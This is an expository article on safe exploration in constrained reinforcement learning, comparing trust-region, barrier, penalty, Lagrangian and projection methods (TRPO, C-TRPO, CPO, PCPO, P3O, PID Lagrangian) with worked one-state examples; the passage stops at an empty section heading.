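# Safe exploration by reshaping policy space: trust regions that contain only safe policies

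## Safe exploration, cost limits and trust regions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and over many rounds it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Failed trials are harmless in a computer game, but a robot or a car that learns in the real world can injure people and break things before it has learned anything useful. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the agent learn while keeping the harm it causes in the process within a set limit.

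A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training repeatedly replaces one policy with another, usually a nearby one. Which policies count as nearby depends on how distance is measured. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) measures distance only by how much the action probabilities change. Its algorithm, TRPO, became a standard one, but it ignores cost. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) changes the measure so that every policy over the cost limit is infinitely far away. The trust region, which is the set of policies close enough to the current one to serve as the next update, then contains only safe policies, meaning those within the cost limit. The resulting algorithm is called Constrained TRPO, or C-TRPO.

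### Safety during training and safety at the end

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often conflate safe exploration, which requires the constraint to hold throughout training, with safe convergence, which requires it to hold only for the final policy. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) distinguish the two in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their examples of safe convergence are training in a simulator and fine-tuning a language model for harmlessness, where any harm from a bad intermediate policy is confined to the laboratory.

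Where the agent learns determines which demand applies. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, point out that an agent with an accurate simulator or a large recorded dataset doesn't need safe exploration, because it can make its mistakes virtually. Robotics and autonomous driving rarely have either. The physics is too complex to simulate perfectly and data for the specific task is scarce, so some of the learning has to happen on the actual machine. Pre-training in simulation helps, but an agent that keeps learning in the real environment still encounters situations outside the region it knows to be safe.

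*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) treats reward and safety asymmetrically. The agent deploys a sequence of policies, one per episode, and the paper adds up how far each falls short of the best achievable reward. A large total is undesirable but tolerable. The cost limit, however, must hold for every policy separately, so a cautious episode cannot make up for a reckless one.

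Safety constraints also differ in strictness. Yang and colleagues require every state the agent visits to satisfy a safety condition. They argue that this is impossible without some prior model, because the agent could then discover that an action leads somewhere dangerous only by taking it. C-TRPO and its relatives use a weaker constraint, limiting the expected cost of each intermediate policy, which still allows individual bad runs. They too have a prerequisite, an initial policy that already respects the limit.

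Wendl and colleagues place trust-region methods in a group that treats safe exploration as the optimisation problem of keeping every iterate inside the permitted set. They say that methods in this group scale well but often neglect exploration itself, the active search for data that would reveal most about the environment. This objection is fair, because a safe trust region limits where the agent may go next without indicating where it would learn the most.

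### The decision problem with a cost limit

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a finite set of states $s$ and of actions $a$, fixed probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state given the present state and action, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later events count for less. Each state-action pair carries a reward $r(s,a)$ and a cost $c(s,a)$. For a policy $\pi$, the expected discounted reward and cost are

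$$V_r(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t), \qquad V_c(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t),$$

and the task is to maximise $V_r(\pi)$ subject to $V_c(\pi) \le b$, where $b$ is the cost limit. A policy that meets the condition is a safe policy, all of them together form the safe set, and the difference $b - V_c(\pi)$ is the margin of the policy $\pi$. With several kinds of cost, each gets its own limit and its own margin, and a safe policy has to respect them all.

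Designers keep cost separate from reward because an agent trained on a single number combining the two can accept more harm for better performance, at whatever rate the designer set. Wendl and colleagues see the separation as a protection against reward hacking, where an agent scores highly through behaviour nobody wanted.

Papers differ on whether to include the factor $1-\gamma$ in front of the sums. Schulman and colleagues leave it out, as do Wendl and colleagues. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf include it, as does *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026). With the factor, the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to one, so $V_c$ is an average cost per step that gives earlier steps more weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 0.25 on this average is equivalent to a limit of 25 without the factor. All policy values and cost limits below include the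 factor.

The smallest example that shows the problem has one state and two actions. The risky action brings reward 1 and cost 1, the other action brings neither, and the agent picks the risky one with probability $p$. The expected reward and the expected cost both equal $p$, whatever the discount factor. If the cost limit is 0.25, the safe set consists of all $p$ from 0 to 0.25. A policy with $p = 0.20$ has a margin of 0.05, and the best safe policy, $p = 0.25$, has no margin. An agent that learns well therefore has to approach the cost limit without ever exceeding it.

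Learning algorithms also need to know which actions are better than the policy's usual behaviour. The advantage $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards, minus what it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from the start. The advantage $A_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the same difference in cost. In the example, the risky action has advantage $1-p$ and the harmless one $-p$, for both reward and cost. These advantages use the plain discounted sum, without the factor $1-\gamma$, so that their averages are on the same scale as changes in $V_r$ and $V_c$. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf multiply the advantages by this factor too, which makes an average of their advantages smaller than the corresponding change in $V_r$ or $V_c$ by exactly that factor.

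### Flat in one space, curved in another

The safe set looks quite different depending on how one describes a policy. The convenient description for theory is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) interpret $d_\pi(s,a)$ using a random stopping time. Suppose the process halts after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. Then $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent's last action before the process halts is $a$, taken in state $s$.

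Expected reward and cost are plain weighted sums of these frequencies, $V_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a)$ and likewise for cost, so they are linear in $d_\pi$. The frequencies cannot take arbitrary values, because visits have to come from somewhere. For each state, the total frequency must equal the share that starts there plus the discounted share that flows in from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

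These equations are linear too. Together with the requirement that no frequency be negative, they define a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. The cost limit adds one more linear inequality, which cuts the polytope with a plane and keeps the side where the cost is within the limit. The remaining region is also a polytope, and finding the best safe policy in it is a linear program, a well-understood kind of problem. In every state that the agent visits with positive frequency, the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is then $d(s,a)$ divided by the total frequency of state $s$. In the one-state example, the polytope is the line segment from 0 to 1, and the cost limit cuts it at 0.25.

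This approach is not feasible for large problems. The linear program has one variable for every state-action pair and needs the transition probabilities, but a robot has a continuum of states and unknown dynamics. Practitioners instead represent the policy with a neural network and adjust its parameters. Milosevic and Scherf stress that the map from these parameters to occupancy measures is highly non-convex. The safe set is convex in the space of occupancy measures, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, but it is generally not convex in the space of parameters.

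Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove the point with a small case. They phrase the constraint as a utility that must reach 0.9; the equivalent statement in terms of cost is that a certain failure may happen with probability at most 0.1. The agent first decides whether to stop or to go on, and if it goes on it decides whether to act carefully or carelessly. Failure means going on and then acting carelessly. Leave discounting aside, and compare two policies:

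- The first goes on with probability 10/11 and is then careless with probability 1/11.
- The second goes on with probability 1/11 and is then careless with probability 10/11.

Either way the failure probability is 10/121, about 0.083, so both policies are safe. Ding and colleagues encode each policy by one number per action, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. The policy halfway between the two sets of numbers flips a fair coin at both decisions and fails with probability 0.25, two and a half times the limit. The first policy is safe because it is cautious at the second decision, and the second policy because it is cautious at the first, but the averaged policy is not cautious enough at either.

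Averaging the occupancy measures instead gives an agent that goes on half the time and is then careless in about 17 per cent of cases, so the failure probability stays at 0.083. This works because the average weights each policy's carelessness by how often that policy reaches the second decision.

Gradient methods take only straight steps in parameter space, and such a step can thus leave the safe set even when it heads towards another safe policy. One can still define distances between policies in the flat space of occupancy measures and carry them over to the parameters. TRPO already does this implicitly, and C-TRPO makes use of this.

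### How TRPO takes a step

TRPO has no cost limit. It maximises reward, and its concern is that a policy update which looks good on the data may turn out badly once the agent behaves differently. The derivation starts from an exact identity for the difference between a current policy $\pi$ and a candidate $\pi'$:

$$V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi) = \sum_{s} d_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,A_r^\pi(s,a),$$

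where $d_{\pi'}(s)$ is the total discounted frequency of state $s$ under the candidate. In words, the gain is the average advantage, under the old policy, of the actions the new one chooses. The trouble sits in $d_{\pi'}(s)$. To know which states the candidate visits, one would have to run it.

Schulman and colleagues therefore substitute the state frequencies of the current policy, for which data exist. The result is the surrogate advantage,

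$$\mathbb{A}_r(\pi') = \sum_{s} d_{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,A_r^\pi(s,a).$$

We can estimate the surrogate from recorded steps by weighting each advantage with the ratio $\pi'(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$, to correct for the old policy having chosen the actions. At the current policy, the surrogate has the same gradient as the true reward, so for small enough changes the two agree. The same formula with $A_c^\pi$ in place of $A_r^\pi$ gives the cost advantage $\mathbb{A}_c(\pi')$, an estimate of how much expected cost will change.

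How small is small enough? The surrogate handles correctly the first moment at which the two policies choose different actions. It goes wrong only after that, when the agent is already in a state the old policy would not have reached and the policies disagree again. The error consequently grows with the square of the probability of disagreement. Schulman and colleagues turn this into a lower bound, which with the normalisation used here reads

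$$V_r(\pi') \ge V_r(\pi) + \mathbb{A}_r(\pi') - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ the largest advantage in absolute value. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$. It is zero for identical distributions and grows without bound as $q$ withdraws probability from something that $p$ does with positive frequency.

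Anyone who maximises the right-hand side at every update gets a policy that never deteriorates, provided the advantages are exact. The bound is far too cautious for practical use, though. In the one-state example with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.20$, the coefficient in front of the KL term is about 317, and the best step by this criterion raises $p$ by 0.0005. So Schulman and colleagues drop the coefficient and impose a fixed limit on the KL divergence. A limit in every state separately would mean as many constraints as states, and they average over the states that the current policy visits:

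$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{A}_r(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \delta .$$

The set of policies that satisfy the condition is TRPO's trust region, and $\delta$ is its radius, set to 0.01 in all the paper's experiments. The theoretical guarantee requires a limit on how much the policy changes in the worst state, but the algorithm limits only the average change across states, so the guarantee no longer applies as stated. The worst-case version could be computed only on cart-pole, a simple balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same.

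For a neural network with parameters $\theta$ even this problem has no closed solution, and TRPO approximates it near the current parameters. Write $x$ for the change in $\theta$. The surrogate becomes linear, $g^\top x$, where $g$ is its gradient. The KL divergence has its minimum at $x = 0$, so its first-order term vanishes and the leading term is quadratic, $\tfrac12 x^\top F x$. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the action probabilities respond to each combination of parameter changes. Maximising $g^\top x$ under the condition $\tfrac12 x^\top F x \le \delta$ is a textbook exercise. At the optimum $g$ must be proportional to $Fx$, which fixes the direction as $F^{-1}g$, and using up the whole allowance fixes the length:

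$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\;F^{-1} g .$$

The direction $F^{-1}g$ is the natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade proposed in 2001. The length of an ordinary gradient step is measured in raw parameter units, which depend on how the network is parameterized. The natural gradient instead rescales each direction by its effect on behaviour. TRPO adds a rule that adapts the step length at every update. On simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with a natural gradient whose fixed step size they had tuned. The fixed-step version did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward, while TRPO learned to do both.

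For a network with many thousands of parameters, $F$ is too large to store or invert, so TRPO approximates $F^{-1}g$ with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $F$ with vectors. Ten iterations sufficed, and computing the products on a tenth of the data kept the extra computation to about that of one more gradient. TRPO then runs a backtracking line search. The formula above gives only the starting length, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also presents it, and the search shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the actual KL divergence is within $\delta$. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps so large that performance collapsed.

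### A plain step across the limit

In the one-state example, with $p$ itself as the parameter, the surrogate advantage of moving from $p$ to $p'$ is $p' - p$. This is exact because with only one state there can be no error in the state frequencies. The gradient is 1, the Fisher matrix is the single number $\frac1p + \frac1{1-p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, and the step length is $\sqrt{2\delta\,p(1-p)}$.

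At $p = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.01$ this gives $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.16} \approx 0.057$. The margin was 0.05. The new policy takes the risky action with probability 0.257, and its expected cost exceeds the limit of 0.25. Steps from other starting points follow the same formula:

| Current $p$ | Margin | Length of the step | New $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.031 | 0.081 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.042 | 0.142 |
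| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.257 |

The steps get longer as the margin gets smaller. TRPO's two checks don't detect the violation, because the surrogate has improved and the exact KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.0089, below the permitted 0.01. The policy exactly at the cost limit is also inside the trust region, at a KL distance of 0.0070 from $p = 0.20$.

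A smaller radius delays the crossing. With $\delta = 0.001$, the agent moves from 0.20 to 0.218, then to 0.236, and crosses on the third step, at 0.255. The line search can also delay the crossing by chance. If the parameter were the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is closer to what a network computes, the first full step would land at 0.263 with a KL divergence of 0.0107. The line search would reject that step for exceeding the KL limit, and if it then halved the step, the agent would land at 0.230, inside the safe set. But the halving enforces the KL limit, not the safety limit, and the next update would start closer to the edge of the safe set.

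The pattern comes from the factor $p(1-p)$ in the step length, which is largest at one half and falls to zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, so steps shrink as the policy comes close to always or never choosing an action. More generally, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf explain that TRPO's policies never become entirely deterministic because the KL-based distance grows to infinity at the boundary of the occupancy polytope, where some action has probability zero. The distance stays finite and smooth at the plane where the cost limit cuts the polytope, because its definition does not include cost.

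## Where a method can put the constraint

The crudest way to make TRPO account for cost is to subtract it from the reward at a fixed rate $\lambda$. In the one-state example, the agent would then maximise $p - \lambda p$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best policy is $p = 1$, at four times the cost limit. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best policy is $p = 0$, which earns nothing. No rate singles out $p = 0.25$, the best policy within the limit. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found the same jump between extremes with a simulated four-legged robot, which earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost outside a narrower safe zone. At a rate of 1 the robot incurred massive costs, and at a rate of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

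The methods below use the limit in the update, as well as the cost. They can add a barrier or penalty to the objective, adjust the rate $\lambda$ during training, cut off the part of the trust region beyond the limit, pull the policy back after the step, or change the distance that defines the trust region.

### Barriers and penalties in the objective

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add a logarithmic barrier to the objective. Their algorithm, Interior-point Policy Optimization, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO that has no KL constraint. PPO clips the ratio $\pi'(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$ to a narrow range around 1, so changing an action's probability beyond that range earns no further credit. With $\mathbb{A}_r^{\text{clip}}$ for the clipped surrogate, IPO maximises

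$$\mathbb{A}_r^{\text{clip}}(\pi') + m \sum_i \log\big(b_i - V_{c_i}(\pi')\big),$$

where $m$ is a fixed weight (the paper writes it as $1/t$) and the sum runs over the constraints. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a margin shrinks to zero, which should keep the policy away from the limit.

The barrier keeps the agent short of the limit even after training has converged. In the one-state example the objective becomes $p + m \log(0.25 - p)$. Its derivative, $1 - m/(0.25 - p)$, is zero where the margin equals $m$, so the agent settles at $p = 0.25 - m$. With $m = 0.05$ it stops at 0.20 and gives up 20 per cent of the attainable reward. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most $m$ times the number of constraints, and the loss in this example equals that bound. Their proof treats any point where the gradient is zero as optimal, which is true for a concave problem, such as one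 over occupancy measures, but not for network parameters in general. The loss is in units of reward, so its relative size depends on the task. If the risky action brought a reward of 10, the same barrier would still reduce the reward by 0.05, but that would be only 2 per cent of what the agent could earn.

A smaller $m$ shrinks the gap but makes the problem harder to optimise. At the optimum of the example, the objective has curvature $1/m$, so plain gradient steps are stable there only with a learning rate below $2m$, which is 0.1 for $m = 0.05$ and 0.002 for $m = 0.001$. This fits the experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which weaker barriers gave higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence. They suggest choosing the weight by binary search.

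The push away from the limit can be useful. In one test, a simulated agent collected apples and had to avoid bombs, and Liu and colleagues loosened the limit to one bomb per episode, at which point it no longer restricted the reward. IPO's agent still kept reducing its cost, ending at about 0.25 bombs per episode. With Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, the cost rose from about 0.8 bombs at the start to the permitted one, while the reward was almost the same as with unconstrained training.

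The barrier also has no value outside the safe set. IPO consequently needs a safe policy to start from and some other rule for getting back after a violation, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Their own algorithm, P3O, replaces the barrier with a penalty that is zero inside the safe set and grows in proportion to the excess outside it. It maximises

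$$\mathbb{A}_r^{\text{clip}}(\pi') - \kappa \sum_i \max\Big\{0,\; V_{c_i}(\pi) + \mathbb{A}_{c_i}^{\text{clip}}(\pi') - b_i\Big\},$$

where the expression after the comma is the predicted excess over the limit. In the example this is $p - \kappa \max\{0, p - 0.25\}$. Below the limit the slope is 1 and above it the slope is $1 - \kappa$, so for any $\kappa$ greater than 1 the peak is exactly at 0.25.

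The penalty works because it has a kink at the limit. A smooth penalty such as $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(p - 0.25)^2$ has no slope there, so the maximum lies beyond the limit by $1/\kappa$, and only an infinite coefficient would remove that excess. The slope of the kinked penalty changes abruptly by $\kappa$ at the limit, so a finite coefficient is enough if it exceeds the rate at which the best attainable reward would rise if the limit were relaxed. This rate is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is 1 in the example. Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised and the original problem have the same solutions if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. However, $\kappa$ has to be strictly larger, because with $\kappa = 1$ every $p$ from 0.25 to 1 scores the same in the example.

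Milosevic and colleagues list P3O with IPO among the penalty methods and object that an explicit penalty leads to suboptimal policies. That is right for a fixed barrier, but for an exact penalty it overstates the case. The difficulty with P3O is a different one. Nobody knows the multiplier in advance, so the safe choice is a large $\kappa$, and a large $\kappa$ has costs of its own:

- The predicted excess relies on the state frequencies of the current policy, as TRPO's surrogate does, and the penalty multiplies the error. Zhang and colleagues bound the total error by a term that grows with $\kappa$, with the number of constraints and with the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies.
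- The gradient jumps at the limit. Take $\kappa = 20$ and plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.005. The agent climbs in steps of 0.005 until it crosses the limit, say to 0.252. There the slope is $-19$, so the next step throws it back to 0.157, and it needs nineteen steps to return. With $\kappa = 2$ it would merely alternate between 0.252 and 0.247.

In practice, clipping stops the larger of these jumps. Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to set the coefficient. One raises $\kappa$ a little at every gradient step, up to a cap. The other rescales the advantages to a standard spread and keeps $\kappa$ fixed. With this rescaling, the same $\kappa$ gave good results on different tasks, and a wide range of values worked well.

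P3O can start from any policy, which is an advantage over IPO, but its penalty applies only when the predicted cost exceeds the limit. Inside the safe set, the agent approaches the limit as fast as it would under PPO. In a navigation task with separate limits for hazards and pillars, the agent first violated the hazard limit, and the pillar limit became harder to keep as it learned to move faster. Both costs were within their limits by the end of training. P3O aims to converge to a safe policy, and its safety during training depends on small policy updates.

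### A multiplier that changes during training

If the right rate is unknown, an algorithm can learn it. It raises $\lambda$ while the policy costs too much and lowers it while there is margin to spare:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(V_c(\pi_k) - b)\big\}.$$

In the Lagrangian, or primal-dual, method, the policy follows the gradient of $V_r - \lambda V_c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ weights the cost. With PPO for the policy step, this is PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses PPO with clipped surrogates for both reward and cost. It also divides the combined gradient by $1 + \lambda$, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause huge steps.

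The multiplier starts to rise only after the policy has crossed the limit, and then it needs time to accumulate. In the one-state example, suppose $p$ takes plain gradient steps with learning rate 0.01, $K_I = 1$, and $\lambda = 0$ when $p$ reaches 0.25. Then $p$ keeps rising and peaks at 0.35 after 16 updates, when $\lambda$ reaches its correct value of 1. But $\lambda$ continues to rise as long as the policy is over the limit. When $p$ returns to 0.25, after about 32 updates, $\lambda$ is 2 and pushes $p$ down to 0.15. The cycle then repeats indefinitely, with the agent over the limit half the time.

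Stooke and colleagues explain such cycles with control theory. The multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it should control. They found this lag in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot. Their analysis also shows that damping could come from the curvature of the reward and the cost as functions of the parameters. In the example both are straight lines, so there is no damping.

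A faster multiplier reduces the overshoot, which in the example is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K_I}$, but on the robots it also reduced the reward. With a very large $K_I$, the multiplier jumped between extremes, and the agent could no longer learn steadily from the reward. Stooke and colleagues note that formal convergence proofs have instead relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

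Their remedy is to borrow the two other terms of a standard PID controller, whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big\{0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max\{0,\, V_c(\pi_k) - V_c(\pi_{k-1})\}\Big\}.$$

Here $\Delta_k = V_c(\pi_k) - b$ is the current excess and $I_k = \max\{0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k\}$ is the accumulated excess. The proportional term reacts at once and adds the missing damping. With $K_P = 20$ and the other settings unchanged, $p$ peaks at about 0.288 after nine updates, then falls back towards 0.25 without oscillating. It approaches the limit from above, the unsafe side, and is still at 0.257 after forty updates. The derivative term responds to rising cost even while the policy is safe, so it can slow the approach to the limit before any violation. On one of the robot tasks, it removed the overshoot that remained with only the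 other two terms.

The controller adds two coefficients to tune, and the right values depend on the scale of the reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, the correct multiplier is too. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. With this change, multiplying the rewards by 10 or 0.1 barely affected the learning curves. Proportional control also made the total violation less sensitive to $K_I$ in all four environments they studied. However, *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference on its tasks between the PID version and an ordinary multiplier combined with TRPO, even after much tuning. On one reaching task, none of the multiplier methods converged.

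The starting value of the multiplier also matters. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 on their simplest robot, which kept it safe but could greatly reduce its reward. A cautious start is not enough, however. Their four-legged robot roughly respected the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The multiplier needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than the update rule could increase it, and the constraint cost spiked.

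A recent reply to the lag is Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, who start from a geometric question: what is the smallest change of parameters that brings an unsafe policy back to the limit? Write $e(\theta) = V_c(\pi_\theta) - b$ for the excess. If it changes linearly with the parameters, the answer is

$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{e(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla e(\theta) \rVert^2}\,\nabla e(\theta).$$

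The flatter the cost, the longer the step needed to reach the limit. Suppose the example policy is at $p = 0.35$ and its parameter is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The slope of the cost there is 0.2275, so the formula gives a step of $-0.44$. The policy lands at $p = 0.258$, slightly over the limit, because the true cost curve is not straight.

CSPO does not take this step directly, since noisy gradients would make it too aggressive. It adds a quadratic penalty to the objective, whose gradient points the same way, and it keeps the ordinary multiplier. Together they act like a single multiplier of size

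$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\,\max\{0, e(\theta)\}}{\lVert \nabla e(\theta_k)\rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the fraction of the excess to remove and a small $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. The second part is in effect a proportional term that works only above the limit and takes its strength from the slope of the cost. It vanishes for safe policies, and Belouadah and colleagues prove that the augmented problem has the same first-order solutions as the original one. The smooth penalty causes no bias here because the multiplier remains to hold the policy at the limit. But the correction begins only after a violation, so CSPO can shorten the time an agent spends outside the safe set and cannot keep it inside.

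### A cut through the trust region

CPO also uses a multiplier, but it computes a new one at every update instead of carrying the old one along. It keeps TRPO's objective and trust region and adds the predicted cost as a second condition:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{A}_r(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) + \mathbb{A}_c(\pi') \le b \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \delta.$$

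For a network, Achiam and colleagues approximate this as TRPO does, with the same reward gradient $g$, Fisher matrix $F$ and step $x$. Let $h$ be the gradient of the cost advantage and $c = V_c(\pi) - b$ the current excess, which is negative for a safe policy. The step then maximises $g^\top x$ under the conditions $c + h^\top x \le 0$ and $\tfrac12 x^\top F x \le \delta$. The trust region is an ellipsoid, and the cost condition cuts it with a plane. The solution is

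$$x = \frac{1}{\tau}\,F^{-1}(g - \nu h),$$

where $\tau$ is the multiplier of the trust region and $\nu$ that of the cut. With a single constraint both have closed formulas.

Whether the plane meets the ellipsoid depends on whether $c^2/(h^\top F^{-1} h)$ is below $2\delta$. If it isn't and the policy is safe, the whole trust region lies on the permitted side, and CPO takes exactly the step that TRPO would take. If it isn't and the policy is unsafe, the whole trust region lies on the forbidden side and the problem has no solution. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the longest permitted step that reduces cost,

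$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{h^\top F^{-1} h}}\;F^{-1}h .$$

In the one-state example, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $p$ itself as the parameter, one update produces the following policies. The last column shows the result for PCPO, the projection method described below.

| Current $p$ | TRPO | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 0.257 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.30 | 0.365 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
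| 0.35 | 0.417 | 0.283 (recovery step) | 0.250 |

At $p = 0.15$ the constraint has no influence on CPO. In the next update it stops the agent exactly at the limit, so if the data understate the cost by 0.01, the agent lands at 0.26 instead. Milosevic and colleagues attribute CPO's tendency to oscillate around the limit to noisy cost estimates combined with a constraint that affects an update only when the update would reach the limit.

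Even perfect data would not make the cut exact, because the cost advantage assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting violation. In the normalisation used here,

$$V_c(\pi') \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is loose. For the step from 0.20 to 0.25 with $\gamma = 0.99$, it allows an expected cost of 0.95, although the true cost is 0.25. A stricter update that Achiam and colleagues derive would keep every policy safe, given exact advantages, but with discount factors close to 1 its steps would be very small.

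CPO adds a safety factor by training a second network to predict the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state, then adding this probability to the cost before applying the limit. In the CPO experiments, this almost completely made up for the approximation errors. A line search also shortens any step that fails the conditions when they are checked on the data. OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, describes a version that accepts a step from a safe policy if the surrogate reward does not fall, the predicted rise in cost fits within the margin and the KL divergence is at most 1.5 times the target.

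The other weakness is that the update problem can have no solution. In the example this happens once $p$ exceeds about 0.316, and a policy with random initial parameters may well start there. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the update exceed the cost limit. Inside the trust region it maximises the surrogate reward minus an exact penalty on the excess, as P3O does, so every policy in the region is allowed and no separate recovery rule is needed. The penalty coefficient still has to be larger than the unknown multiplier.

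### A projection after the step

One can also let the agent choose its step without regard to cost and repair the result before it acts. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, first take TRPO's step, to an intermediate policy, and then replace this policy with the closest one that satisfies the linearised constraint. Their algorithm, PCPO, has a closed formula:

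$$x = x_{\text{TRPO}} - \max\left\{0,\; \frac{h^\top x_{\text{TRPO}} + c}{h^\top L^{-1} h}\right\} L^{-1} h .$$

The numerator is the predicted excess after TRPO's step. The matrix $L$ defines the distance used to decide which point is "closest". This is the ordinary distance between parameters if $L$ is the identity matrix, and approximately the KL divergence if $L$ is the Fisher matrix. The choice can affect where training ends, because the two versions converge to different stationary points. If there are several constraints, the method has to project onto them one after another, repeatedly.

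PCPO can always compute an update, even from an unsafe policy. From $p = 0.35$ it first moves to 0.417, which the agent never tries out, and then back to 0.25. This final policy is outside the trust region: its KL divergence from the current policy is about 0.023, more than twice the limit, and the estimates used to justify the step are less reliable at that distance. The paper's bound on the next violation is the same as CPO's if the current policy is safe, but looser if it is unsafe, because the radius $\delta$ in the bound grows by $c^2/(2h^\top F^{-1}h)$. Here that increase is 0.022, which more than triples $\delta$.

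CPO and PCPO also differ in a way the table does not show, which appears only when the policy can move in at least two directions. Suppose the policy is exactly at the limit and the reward gradient makes an angle of 30 degrees with the cost gradient, with angles measured in the geometry of the Fisher matrix. CPO takes the best step that does not raise the cost, using the whole radius of the trust region to move along the limit. PCPO uses most of the radius to move across the limit, and the projection then cancels that movement. The remaining movement along the limit is half as long as CPO's step, so the gain in reward is also half as large.

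This is probably what Milosevic and colleagues have in mind when they write that projection hinders reward maximisation, and Sun and colleagues call the resulting policies too conservative. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues found the opposite on their own four tasks, where PCPO earned about 15 per cent more reward than its competitors. The geometry guarantees a shorter step only when both methods start from the same safe policy at the limit. In real runs, PCPO may gain from recovering more quickly after violations.

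### A change in the distance

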